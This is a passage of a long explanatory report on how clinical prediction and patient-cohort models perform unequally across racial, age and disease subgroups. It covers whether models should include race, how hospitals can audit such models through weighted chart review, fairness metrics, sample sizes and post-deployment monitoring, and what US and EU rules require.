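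Many performance gaps between patient groups are small. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports an AUROC of 0.82 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients. The gap between patients aged 50–64 (0.86) and those aged 65 or over (0.82) was slightly larger. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* reports a mean AUROC, over 50 repeats of the training, of 0.713 for Hispanic patients and 0.726 for White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. A similar gap was significant in a larger dataset, but a difference of 0.013 would hardly change anyone's care.

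Some studies find no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes two tools that look for social needs in health records. One performed poorly for non-White and Hispanic patients, but the other showed no meaningful difference between racial and ethnic groups. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* describes a model that detects weak pumping of the heart. Its developers trained it on an almost entirely non-Hispanic White population, but in a separate test it performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. The childhood obesity models described earlier did slightly better for African American children and children on Medicaid.

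### Three studies of hospital models

Mortality models are useful for studying bias because death is a reliable label. Doctors may miss a diagnosis of asthma or Crohn's disease, but hospitals record almost every death on their wards.

In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care, using data from the first six hours. They trained the model on records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV dataset, and tested it on 9,806 other patients there. The overall AUROC was 0.897. The table shows the results by race, with the average predicted risk calculated from the calibration gaps.

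| Group | Patients | AUROC | Died within 30 days | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,465 | 0.888 | 9.4% | 9.8% |
| Black | 895 | 0.906 | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| Hispanic | 348 | 0.878 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Asian | 272 | 0.881 | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| Other or unknown | 1,826 | 0.914 | 16.7% | 13.7% |

Black patients and patients of other or unknown race had the largest calibration errors, even though an audit of AUROC alone would rank these two groups as the best served. The model overestimated Black patients' risk by about a third and underestimated the risk of patients of other or unknown race by about a fifth. Overestimates can also do harm, because hospitals may use such predictions to guide conversations with families as well as to decide whom to watch closely.

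Both errors are larger than we would expect from chance in a single comparison, at roughly 2.7 standard errors for Black patients and 3.5 for the "other or unknown" group. The researchers checked 18 subgroups without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so the result for Black patients is less certain. The 16.7% death rate in the "other or unknown" group suggests that some of its members arrived too ill for staff to ask about race. If so, the group is partly defined by how ill its members were on arrival, and we can learn little about race from its results.

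The gaps by age were much larger than those by race. AUROC was 0.955 for patients under 50 and 0.853 for those aged 80 or over, while it differed by only 0.013 between men and women. AUROC fell even lower, to 0.727, when the model was tested on records from 208 other hospitals in the United States, largely because those records contained only 18% of the features the model used.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found that model performance varied more by a patient's disease than by sex. They predicted death within two weeks for 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. AUROC was 0.87 for patients with infections, 0.86 for circulatory disease, 0.82 for respiratory disease, 0.77 for cancers and 0.75 for a group made up mainly of patients receiving palliative care. Performance was consistent between men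 and women and varied by age. The comparison did not include race.

The Toronto team also tried adding information about 18 long-term conditions to the model, which kept performance balanced across subgroups. Adding groups of diagnosis codes improved overall performance but widened the gaps between diseases.

These gaps also changed over time. When one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test for heart failure, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental and developmental disorders. A change in the use of a test for blood clots lowered AUROC by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and 0.11 for those with cancers. A model's performance for a group may therefore go from good to poor within a year of adoption, even if neither the patients nor the model has changed.

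Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested models that predict death in intensive care, failure of a transplanted kidney, and the urgency of cases arriving by ambulance. The mortality data came from an older dataset from the same Boston hospital. For mortality, AUROC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, the only statistically significant difference by race or sex. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients, and 0.36 for Black women. Part of that difference comes from a lower death rate among Black patients (9%, against 13% overall), but this doesn't explain the gap in AUROC.

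Of two mortality models built on records from the same hospital, one ranks Black patients by risk slightly more accurately than average and the other less accurately. The models differ in design and in the years and hours of data they use. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one model applies to another, even if both predict the same event in similar patients.

For kidney transplants, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.49 for women and 0.61 for men, and 0.51 for older patients and 0.72 for younger ones. AUROC was almost the same for women (0.94) and men (0.95). In the ambulance data, the model identified 86% of the most urgent cases overall, 78% of those among children and 67% of those where the patient's age was missing. The ambulance figures are unreliable because a manual check suggested that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong.

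Roller and colleagues argue that hospitals should still use models that perform unequally across subgroups if the models come with documentation, like a drug's package insert, that lists performance for each subgroup and identifies where training data were limited. They also warn that such transparency must not become a substitute for fairness. This approach is sensible where no better tool exists, but it relies on clinicians reading the documentation and knowing how to act on it.

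### Whether a model should include race

If a model performs worse for a racial group, one response is to add patients' race as an input. However, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions in the United States have moved away from race-based tools.

Critics object that developers have treated race, a social category, as though it were biological. The California Health Care Foundation makes this argument about tools used across American medicine, and adds that they delay diagnosis and restrict access to treatment. Critics also object that a racial average provides little information about an individual patient. The Digital Medicine Society argues in a toolkit for hospitals that individual care should rely on specific, relevant facts about the patient instead of a broad racial category.

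The standard example is the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Versions with a race correction overestimated the kidney function of Black patients, which contributed to delays in joining the transplant waiting list. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from this equation and from three other tools, for lung function, vaginal birth after a caesarean, and anaemia in pregnancy. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients then moved onto or up the kidney transplant list. According to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024), 63 of them received a kidney in 2023.

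The argument for including race in prediction models is that it makes them more accurate. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using data from 4,230 patients who had had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. The researchers built one model without race and another that included race and allowed its effect to vary with the cancer's stage. They counted errors at a 5% risk threshold, which they set low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

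| Measure | Race in model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed | No | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.9 |
| Recurrences missed | Yes | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.6 |
| Others wrongly flagged | No | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% | 5.6 |
| Others wrongly flagged | Yes | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 17.8 |

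Without race, the model gives patients with identical tumours and treatment the same predicted risk. That risk tends to be too low for Hispanic patients, so more of those whose cancer will return fall below the threshold. Including race also improved calibration for Black patients. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. A slope of 1.51 means predictions were too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk ones.

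Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out may worsen predictions for minority patients and contribute to disparities in care, but their table shows more mixed results. With or without race, the model had an overall AUROC of 0.75 and missed about 7% of recurrences. Judging by the group sizes and recurrence rates, including race reduced missed recurrences from about 27 to 18 among minority patients but raised them from about 7 to 17 among White patients, so it mostly shifted them from one group to another. Including race also led to many more false alarms for minority patients, and the gap in false alarms between groups tripled.

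The researchers weighed these effects against each other by calculating net benefit, which credits a model for each recurrence it catches and penalizes it for each false alarm. At a 5% threshold, the penalty is one-nineteenth of the credit. As a share of the highest possible score, including race raised net benefit from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and from 65.2% to 66.2% for Hispanic patients. It lowered net benefit from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients and from 62.7% to 60.4% for White patients. Intensive follow-up for all Hispanic patients scored 67.5%, higher than either model, so at this threshold it may be the best way to treat them fairly.

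Much of the dispute concerns different uses of race. The kidney equation uses race to correct a measurement, based on an assumption about how Black and White bodies differ. The cancer model uses race to help predict a later event, so researchers can compare predictions with outcomes to check whether race improves them. However, Khor and colleagues cite studies in which a kidney equation without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for White patients. Whether this harms patients depends on how doctors use the estimate. A low estimate may move a patient up the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the kidneys clear.

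Including race can also cause harm if the model predicts the wrong target. In the cost example, a model given only the number of conditions would predict the average across both groups, $3,800 per condition, and would accept Black and White patients alike once they had four conditions. Adding race would make the cost predictions more accurate but bring back the disparity. Missed diagnoses cause the same problem, because a model that includes race can learn that doctors diagnose one group less often. Obermeyer's work supports both sides of this argument, since his 2019 study exposed a faulty target and he also co-wrote the study in which a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk of colorectal cancer.

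Race may be less necessary in risk models that use better information about patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, built a model to predict heart attack, stroke and heart failure in 23,795 Americans with type 2 diabetes. It outperformed PREVENT, the American Heart Association's 2023 risk equations, even after the researchers removed race and ethnicity. The model also used income, employment, education, insurance and housing, which may carry much of the information that race would otherwise provide.

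The comparison with PREVENT is weak evidence because PREVENT scored 0.485 for ranking patients, slightly worse than chance, which suggests a problem with the test. The new model also ranked Black participants least accurately, both among all patients and among those without earlier heart disease. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model, instead of a single rule for all tools. The evidence for these criteria mainly concerns bias against Black patients, and Runquist identifies gaps in the evidence for other groups.

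### What causes the gaps

Researchers most often attribute bias to unrepresentative data. In Alluhaibi's count of the causes reported by the reviewed studies, 38% concerned the make-up of the data, 21% the design of the algorithm and 19% the labels. These are the causes researchers suspected, not all of which they tested. The true share of label problems is probably higher than 19%, because a team that tests a model against a faulty label cannot detect the fault.

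*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* more usefully divides the causes of unfairness into three: models chosen to suit the majority, too few minority patients to learn from, and outcomes that depend on unrecorded factors. Adding data from minority patients directly addresses the second cause. It may help with the first, but does little about the third.

The best-documented cause of bias is a proxy target, such as the use of health costs to stand in for illness in Obermeyer's study. The researchers had a separate measure of illness, so they could show that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. More data would not have helped, because the software would have learned the same pattern of unequal spending more precisely.

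The effect of missing data is harder to isolate. The asthma study described earlier found gaps in the records and errors in the same group of children, but could not show that one caused the other. In the Boston intensive-care study, a simple model given only the number of times staff had taken each measurement, and none of the results, had an AUROC of 0.790, about the same as that of SAPS-II, a standard severity score (0.793). Like missing laboratory tests, these counts would distort the model's predictions if staff measured one racial group less often at the same level of illness, but the study did not test for this.

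Small samples are a common but often untested explanation for worse performance in some groups. The pancreatic cancer team attributes its model's lower AUROC for Black patients partly to their smaller number in the data. That is plausible, but other results don't fit this explanation. In the older Boston data, predictions were worse for Black patients, who made up 9% of the total, than for Asian patients (2%) or Hispanic patients (3%). When the postpartum depression team reduced the number of White patients in its data, the gap for Hispanic patients did not fully disappear.

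The colorectal study gives more direct evidence that small samples matter. Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each racial group, which lets the effect of each risk factor differ between groups but leaves fewer patients to fit each model. Compared with the single model without race, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.75 for White patients, from 0.79 to 0.74 for Black patients, and from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic patients and Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. Only about 60 people in the last group had a recurrence, too few to estimate the effects of all the risk factors reliably.

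Some gaps reflect real differences between groups. Bowel cancer returned more often in Black patients than in White patients, though this may reflect unequal living conditions and care. Age is among the strongest predictors of death in intensive care, so a model has less information to tell patients apart when all of them are over 80. For kidney transplants, Roller and colleagues suggest that the usual blood test is less reliable for frail patients with little muscle, which may explain the worse predictions for older people. More records wouldn't fix this, but a hospital could use a different test.

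## How to audit a cohort model subgroup by subgroup

Obermeyer's team checked the cost software's predictions against patients' health. An audit of a cohort model similarly compares the model's decisions with better evidence of who has the condition, separately for each subgroup.

Sun and colleagues propose a sequence for phenotype definitions: list the groups of interest, decide which kind of error matters most, write the definition, obtain a reference standard, calculate the measures, and revise the definition. They give the example of a definition that requires a year of continuous observation or a hospital stay. If this lowers sensitivity for Black patients with less contact with the hospital, researchers can drop the requirement and calculate again. For a model that a hospital already owns or plans to buy, the sequence becomes:

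1. State what the cohort is for and which error does more harm.
2. Choose the subgroups, including combinations and disease groups.
3. Obtain a reference standard that covers patients the model left out.
4. Choose the measures, and decide how large a gap would count as a problem.
5. Calculate each measure for each subgroup, with its uncertainty.
6. Repeat the audit after deployment.

### State the use and the worse error

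Auditors should first choose how to measure fairness and put that choice in writing before anyone sees results. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever measure makes the model look fair.

| Use of the cohort | Worse error | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing trial invitations to everyone on the list | Writing to people without the disease | Precision |
| Searching for an undiagnosed disease | Missing someone who has it | Sensitivity |
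| Offering places on an extra-care programme | Leaving out someone who needs it | Sensitivity, judged by health and not by cost |
| Studying how a disease progresses | Including only the severe cases | Sensitivity at each level of severity |
| Showing a clinician similar past patients | Showing patients who are not alike | Precision among the neighbours |

Auditors also have to decide how much of the system to test. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of face recognition. Software cannot identify a face that an earlier program failed to detect, so a test using only detected faces misses every detection error. The amyloidosis comparison had the same weakness, because it dropped 64 of 240 confirmed cases for lack of a usable prediction. A cohort audit should start from everyone who might have the condition and count patients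 lost at any step as missed.

A test on stored records also leaves out what staff do with the model's list of patients. If coordinators phone the people on the list but skip those who need an interpreter, the final cohort will lack those patients even though the model selected them. Barocas and colleagues recommend testing a system where people use it when the aim is to measure the whole process, though this costs more.

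### Choose the subgroups

Most researchers choose subgroups by demographic characteristics. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% included demographic groups, 19% included socioeconomic groups and 14% included clinical groups, such as patients with a particular disease. Only 8% compared patients by insurance and 7% by income.

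They also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford's hospitals, asking among other things whether the tool might harm some groups more than others. Across 28 interviews, participants identified 11 further groups at risk, most of them socioeconomic or clinical. Six of the 11 came up in interviews about a single tool, which flags repeat laboratory tests that are unlikely to show a change. A few hours of interviews may therefore reveal a group that no standard list includes. However, all three tools were at one institution, and the interviews recorded people's concerns without measuring whether the tools harmed those groups.

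For a cohort model, a sensible list would include:

- race, sex, age, insurance, income and preferred language;
- combinations of these, such as older Black women;
- disease subtype, severity and other illnesses;
- the hospital site, and whether patients mainly attend clinics or emergency departments;
- the length of the record.

Visit type matters because the Crohn's definitions differed by it, and the amount of data in each record matters because much of the harm to minority patients comes from sparse records. Patients with no recorded race should form their own group, because dropping them could remove the people with the least contact with the hospital.

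How auditors define the groups affects the result. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a study that found 14 schemes for classifying race in 60 papers on fairness, and another that found that small changes to the definitions could double the measured disparity. The audit should report the categories, who assigned them and whether patients reported their own.

Combining attributes soon produces too many subgroups to test properly. Two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and two kinds of insurance make 60 subgroups. A hospital with 2,000 patients who have the condition would average 33 cases in each, and far fewer in the smallest. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and must account for other factors that affect performance, from exploratory ones, which look for leads. An audit can do both by naming perhaps five comparisons in advance,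 reviewing enough charts to test them properly, and reporting results for the other subgroups as leads to investigate.

A performance gap between two groups can come from another factor, such as age or severity. The audit should report the unadjusted gap first, because that is what patients experience. It should then compare patients of similar age and severity to look for the cause. An adjusted comparison alone can hide the harm. If a model misses mild cases, and one group's cases are mostly mild, adjusting for severity makes the gap disappear while the group remains underrepresented in the cohort.

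### Read the charts of excluded patients

Clinicians reviewing charts should work from written criteria, without knowing the model's classifications, and two of them should review a shared sample to measure how often they agree. The reviewers also need to read the charts of patients the model excluded.

Suppose a subgroup has 10,000 patients, of whom the model includes 150 and excludes 9,850. Reviewers read 50 of the included charts and confirm the condition in 40, so precision is 80%. They then read 200 excluded charts and find two cases that the model missed.

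Two in 200 sounds negligible, and an auditor who simply pooled the reviewed charts would find that the model had caught 40 of 42 cases, or 95%. But the reviewers read a third of the included charts and only about 2% of the excluded ones, so each chart must count for the number of patients it represents:

included cases ≈ 40 × (150/50) = 120

missed cases ≈ 2 × (9,850/200) = 98.5

sensitivity ≈ 120 / (120 + 98.5) ≈ 55%

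The model misses nearly half of the people with the condition in this subgroup. Suppose it selects 1,800 of the hospital's other 90,000 patients, again with 80% precision, and reviewers find two cases in 1,000 excluded charts. The model then finds about 1,440 cases and misses about 176, a sensitivity of 89%. An audit limited to included patients would show 80% precision in both groups and miss the 34-point gap in sensitivity.

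#### How sure the estimate is

The 55% sensitivity estimate depends on two charts. The 95% confidence interval for two cases in 200 is about 0.1% to 3.6%, or 12 to 351 missed patients. Even if the figure of 120 included cases were exact, sensitivity could be anywhere from 25% to 91%. The audit should report this range with the estimate. It should also give an interval for the difference between groups, because the groups' own intervals can overlap even when the difference is real.

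Reading more charts narrows the range slowly. If reviewers found 20 cases in 2,000 excluded charts, the estimate would still be 55%, with a range of about 44% to 67%. At 15 minutes a chart, the review would take clinicians 500 hours for one subgroup.

Concentrating on the charts where missed cases are most likely reduces the number that reviewers need to read. Suppose 850 of the excluded patients have some trace of the condition, such as a related drug, a word in a note or a score just below the cut-off, and 9,000 have none. Reviewers read 200 charts from each set and find 19 cases in the first and none in the second. The first set then holds about 81 missed cases (19/200 × 850), estimated far more precisely than before. The rate in the second set is probably below 1.5%, but that set could still hold up to 135 more cases. Sensitivity would be about 60% if the second set held no cases and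 36% if it held 135.

Chart review, like the algorithms that infer gender, can't find information that nobody recorded. If a cheap test for the condition exists, testing a random sample of excluded patients gives a better reference standard. If testing isn't possible, auditors should describe the result as sensitivity among patients whose charts show the condition.

### Choose measures, knowing that they conflict

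The three fairness criteria usually can't all hold at once, so almost any model will fail an audit that requires all of them. The invented model used earlier to define precision has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, but its precision is 64% in group a, where 10% of patients have the condition, and 25% in group b, where 2% do. Out of every 1,000 patients in each group, it selects 125 (12.5%) from group a, of whom 80 are true cases, and 65 (6.5%) from group b, of whom 16 are true cases.

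To see what equal precision would require, let s be sensitivity, p precision, π prevalence and f the share of people without the condition whom the model wrongly includes. These are linked by

f = s × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

If two groups have the same sensitivity and precision but different prevalence, their false positive rates have to differ. For group b to reach 64% precision with 80% sensitivity, the model could wrongly include only nine of the 980 people without the condition, or 0.9% instead of 5%. Raising group b's cut-off would reduce the false positives, but the model would also miss more cases. To equalise selection rates instead, the model would have to include 60 more people from group b, at most four of whom could have the condition.

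The audit starts with the cohort's intended use because that determines which metric matters most. If the hospital is searching for undiagnosed disease, equal sensitivity matters most, and staff can plan for the low precision in group b. If everyone on the list gets an invasive test, 25% precision may be unacceptable whatever the sensitivity.

#### What the 2026 review recommends

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, catalogued 63 fairness metrics from 42 studies, updating the 2025 review that counted 62. Researchers had designed only 19 of them for health care. Of the 63, 48 compare predictions with recorded outcomes and 33 depend on a cut-off. The review's verdicts on the metrics most relevant to cohorts are:

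| Compared between subgroups | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended with a calibration measure | Measures only how well the model ranks patients |
| Net benefit | Recommended where the threshold has a clinical rationale | Weighs benefits against harms |
| Selection rate among patients with similar legitimate risk factors | Recommended if those factors don't interact with group membership | Allows for real differences in illness |
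| Sensitivity and false-positive rate, reported together | Use with caution | Depend on a cut-off that may be arbitrary |
| Precision and negative predictive value, reported together | Use with caution | Same |
| Equalised odds, which combines sensitivity and false-positive rate | Inadvisable | No clear way to combine them |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Inadvisable | Favours groups with higher prevalence |
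| F1 score | Inadvisable | A flawed model can score higher than a sound one |

Sensitivity and precision deserve more weight in a cohort audit than the review gives them. A hand-written definition gives no scores, so it has no AUROC, and a hospital that has already set a cut-off needs to know how the model performs at that cut-off. The review's judgment of F1 fits the evidence well, though. The trial-matching system for cancer patients passed an F1 test that could have hidden a much larger gap in sensitivity.

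Metrics that use recorded outcomes rely on those outcomes being fair. Matos and colleagues note that such metrics can preserve existing inequities, and that comparing selection rates might have revealed the problem in the cost software earlier. They consider it justified to compare performance against prostate biopsy results, because biopsy detects aggressive cancer reliably. Even then, they suggest checking whether known risk factors explain any difference in selection rates, because an unexplained difference may point to a missing risk factor or to skewed selection of patients. A cohort audit can do the same by reporting selection rates next to sensitivity.

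Net benefit needs one more number, the lowest probability t at which including a patient is worthwhile:

net benefit = s × π − f × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose t is 20%, meaning that staff accept four unnecessary chart checks for each patient found. Each false positive then offsets a quarter of a true case. The net benefit per 1,000 patients is 80 − 45/4, or about 69, in group a and 16 − 49/4, or about 4, in group b. The model helps group b only slightly, and would not help at all if staff accepted only three unnecessary checks per patient found. Some difference is inevitable because group b has fewer cases to find. Dividing by the number of people with the condition shows that group a gets 69% of the highest possible benefit and group b only 19%.

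The audit also needs a threshold for action. Matos and colleagues point out that a drop in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have very different consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60. They favour setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group over requiring equal performance. A hospital might combine the two rules, for example by requiring at least 75% sensitivity in every subgroup and investigating any gap above 10 percentage points.

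### Extra checks for similarity tools

When a tool returns similar patients, there is often no diagnosis to check the result against, so the audit needs other tests.

**Precision among the top k.** The auditor draws a random sample of patients from each subgroup and collects each patient's k nearest neighbours. Clinicians judge whether each pair is alike for the stated purpose, such as choosing a treatment. They should also judge pairs that match the sampled patients with random patients of the same age and sex, mixed in without labels. Suppose the audit takes 40 patients per subgroup and five neighbours for each, giving 200 pairs. Clinicians accept 150 pairs in the majority (75%) and 90 in a minority (45%). If they also accept 40% of the random pairs in both groups, the software beats chance by 35 percentage points for the majority but only five for the minority. Because the five pairs from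 one patient tend to succeed or fail together, the uncertainty depends more on the 40 patients than on the 200 pairs.

**Distance to the nearest neighbours.** The auditor compares subgroups on the median distance to the kth neighbour and on the share of patients with no neighbour inside the tool's cut-off. Long distances show that a group has few close peers in the data, but matches can be poor even when distances are short. In the severity example, the records captured half of the minority's illness, so the distance between a minority patient and a much healthier majority patient was zero.

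**The neighbours' make-up.** The auditor calculates what share of a group's neighbours belong to the same group and compares it with the group's share of all patients. A high or low figure isn't necessarily a fault. Patients with sickle cell disease in the United States should match mostly with other Black patients, but for a common condition, a high figure might mean that the tool matches on race or language instead of illness. In the severity example, the minority group made up 3% of all patients and 5.8% of a minority patient's neighbours. Those shares don't reveal that the neighbours' outcomes predicted an average risk of about 13% for the group, when its members' actual risk averaged 25%. Comparing predicted with observed outcomes in each subgroup would expose the error, provided the hospital records the outcome equally well for everyone.

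**Cluster stability.** The auditor repeats the clustering on a new random sample of the patients and finds the new cluster that best matches each original one, using the Jaccard coefficient on patients present in both runs. If an original cluster has 60 such patients, the best match has 50, and they share 40, the coefficient is 40/(60 + 50 − 40), or 0.57. The average over perhaps 100 repeats shows whether a small cluster is a consistent finding or an accident of the sample. Stable clusters can still be wrong, as in the earlier k-means example, where the method would split the majority at nearly the same place every time and never separate the small group.

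An auditor can also test how the tool handles thin records by taking patients with full records, deleting a random half of each person's visits, and running the search again. If few of the original neighbours reappear, patients whose records really are that thin are probably getting poor matches. Real records are often missing specialist visits in particular, so random deletion may understate the loss in match quality.

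### Swapping one word for a language model

A language model's decision may depend on the words a note uses to describe the patient. To test this, the auditor changes only one demographic word in each of a set of charts, such as "Black" to "white", and compares the model's decisions on the original and edited versions. The trial-screening experiment that found lower eligibility scores for homeless patients used this method.

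Language models can answer differently when given the same text twice, so the audit needs a baseline. Suppose the model changes its decision on 15 of 500 charts when the auditor runs the same text again, and on 40 when the race label changes. About 25 of those 40 changes are then probably due to the label. The direction of the changes also matters. If the model drops 35 of the 40 patients from the cohort when the label changes from "white" to "Black", it is treating the label as a reason for exclusion. If it drops 20 and adds 20, the label makes decisions less reliable without favouring either group.

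Some swaps produce nonsense, such as a pregnant man, and others change how likely a diagnosis is, as swapping race does for sickle cell disease. The auditor should leave those charts out. A note can also reveal race through a name, an address or a language, so a model may pass the one-word test and still respond to those details.

Like the trial-screening experiment, this test can't detect harm from missing information, because both versions of a chart have the same gaps. Auditors still need to read the charts of excluded patients.

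### Repeat the audit after deployment

In the Toronto hospitals, a change in how often doctors ordered one blood test lowered AUROC sharply for some disease groups and much less for others. Matos and colleagues call a similar problem fairness drift, in which groups that benefited less from a model at the start may be the first to lose that benefit as it ages. They cite a study of models that predict complications after surgery at US veterans' hospitals. Researchers built the models on 2013 data and tracked their performance for ten years. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white patients, which widened the gap between them.

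Every month, a hospital can rerun checks that need no chart review, such as the share of each subgroup included in the cohort, the share with no usable score and the median distance to neighbours. A sudden change in one subgroup is a reason to look further, though it may have a harmless cause, such as a new clinic opening. The hospital could repeat the chart review every year, and again whenever it changes its laboratory tests, coding rules, record software or model version.

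Reviewers should judge some charts from each round again in the next, because their standards can shift. The hospital should also continue reviewing excluded charts. Once doctors rely on the list, they may stop looking for the disease in patients who aren't on it, and the record will then contain fewer of the diagnoses that could reveal the model's mistakes.

### Who has to audit

In the United States, the law closest to an audit duty is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new rule under it that covers "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). According to the American College of Radiology, health care organisations had to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools by 1 May 2025. This duty applies to tools that use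 race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and hospitals must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the definition covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, provided the tool supports clinical decisions. A model that selects patients for extra care would probably count, while one that only assembles a research cohort might not. But the cost software in Obermeyer's study did not use race as an input, so a hospital could meet the duty to identify tools without ever examining it. The rule also does not prescribe a subgroup audit.

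Federal requirements narrowed in several ways during 2026, as Runquist notes. In June, HHS announced that a federal court had struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The department still enforces the protections for race, national origin, age, disability and other aspects of sex. In July, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, reports that the change took effect immediately, without public comment. Nearly all the gaps that studies have found in clinical models are unintended, so the change removes one of the main legal reasons to look for them. Section 1557 has its own regulations,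 and it isn't clear how the July change will affect software cases under them.

Vendors will also have to tell hospitals less. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified record software have had to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer, including its intended population, training data, known limits and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label in a letter about the plan to abolish it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued the final rule in October 2026, and Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that it eliminates the model cards. The rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists its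 aims as less burden on developers, more flexibility and more innovation. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more specific requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, their instructions must state how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. Under strict conditions, developers may also process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, which removes one obstacle to an audit. These duties may not apply to a tool that a hospital uses only to build research cohorts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements,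 so developers need to check which dates apply.

In American hospitals, much of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever buys the software. Runquist provides an equity checklist to complete before purchase, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many uninsured patients. A contract can require the vendor to share performance by subgroup and let the hospital run its own tests. Barocas and colleagues explain that audits need both developers and outsiders. Developers know how the parts of their system fit together. Outsiders are more credible and may notice gaps that the developers overlook, but they often see only the system's inputs and outputs. The hospital has to do the chart review in any case, because the vendor doesn't have the charts of the patients its software left out.

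## When an audit result misleads

An auditor can follow every step in the previous section and still reach the wrong conclusion. The most common reason is that a subgroup has too few patients with the condition.

### How many patients an audit needs

Only patients who have the condition count towards sensitivity, so their number limits how precise the estimate can be. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

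n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. If 1% of patients have the condition, a group needs 24,600 patients to supply 246 cases. If the group makes up 3% of the hospital's patients, the hospital needs about 820,000 patients in total.

Comparing sensitivity between two groups takes more cases than estimating it in one. With 246 cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference is 7 points. An audit needs about 290 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, and about 1,090 in each if the sensitivities are 80% and 75%.

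Validation sets are often small. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026) includes a validation study with a reference set of 145 patients, of whom seven were African American, one was Native American, and 19 were of unknown race. Even if all seven African American patients had the condition and an algorithm found six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group would run from 42% to nearly 100%.

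When a subgroup has only a few patients, its result can vary widely from one test set to the next. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, from ultrasound scans. One model's AUROC for Black patients was 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50 on three test sets, each with four or five scans from Black patients. With two healthy and two diseased hearts, AUROC can take only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The researchers conclude that the evidence is too limited to show that either model works for any racial or sex subgroup.

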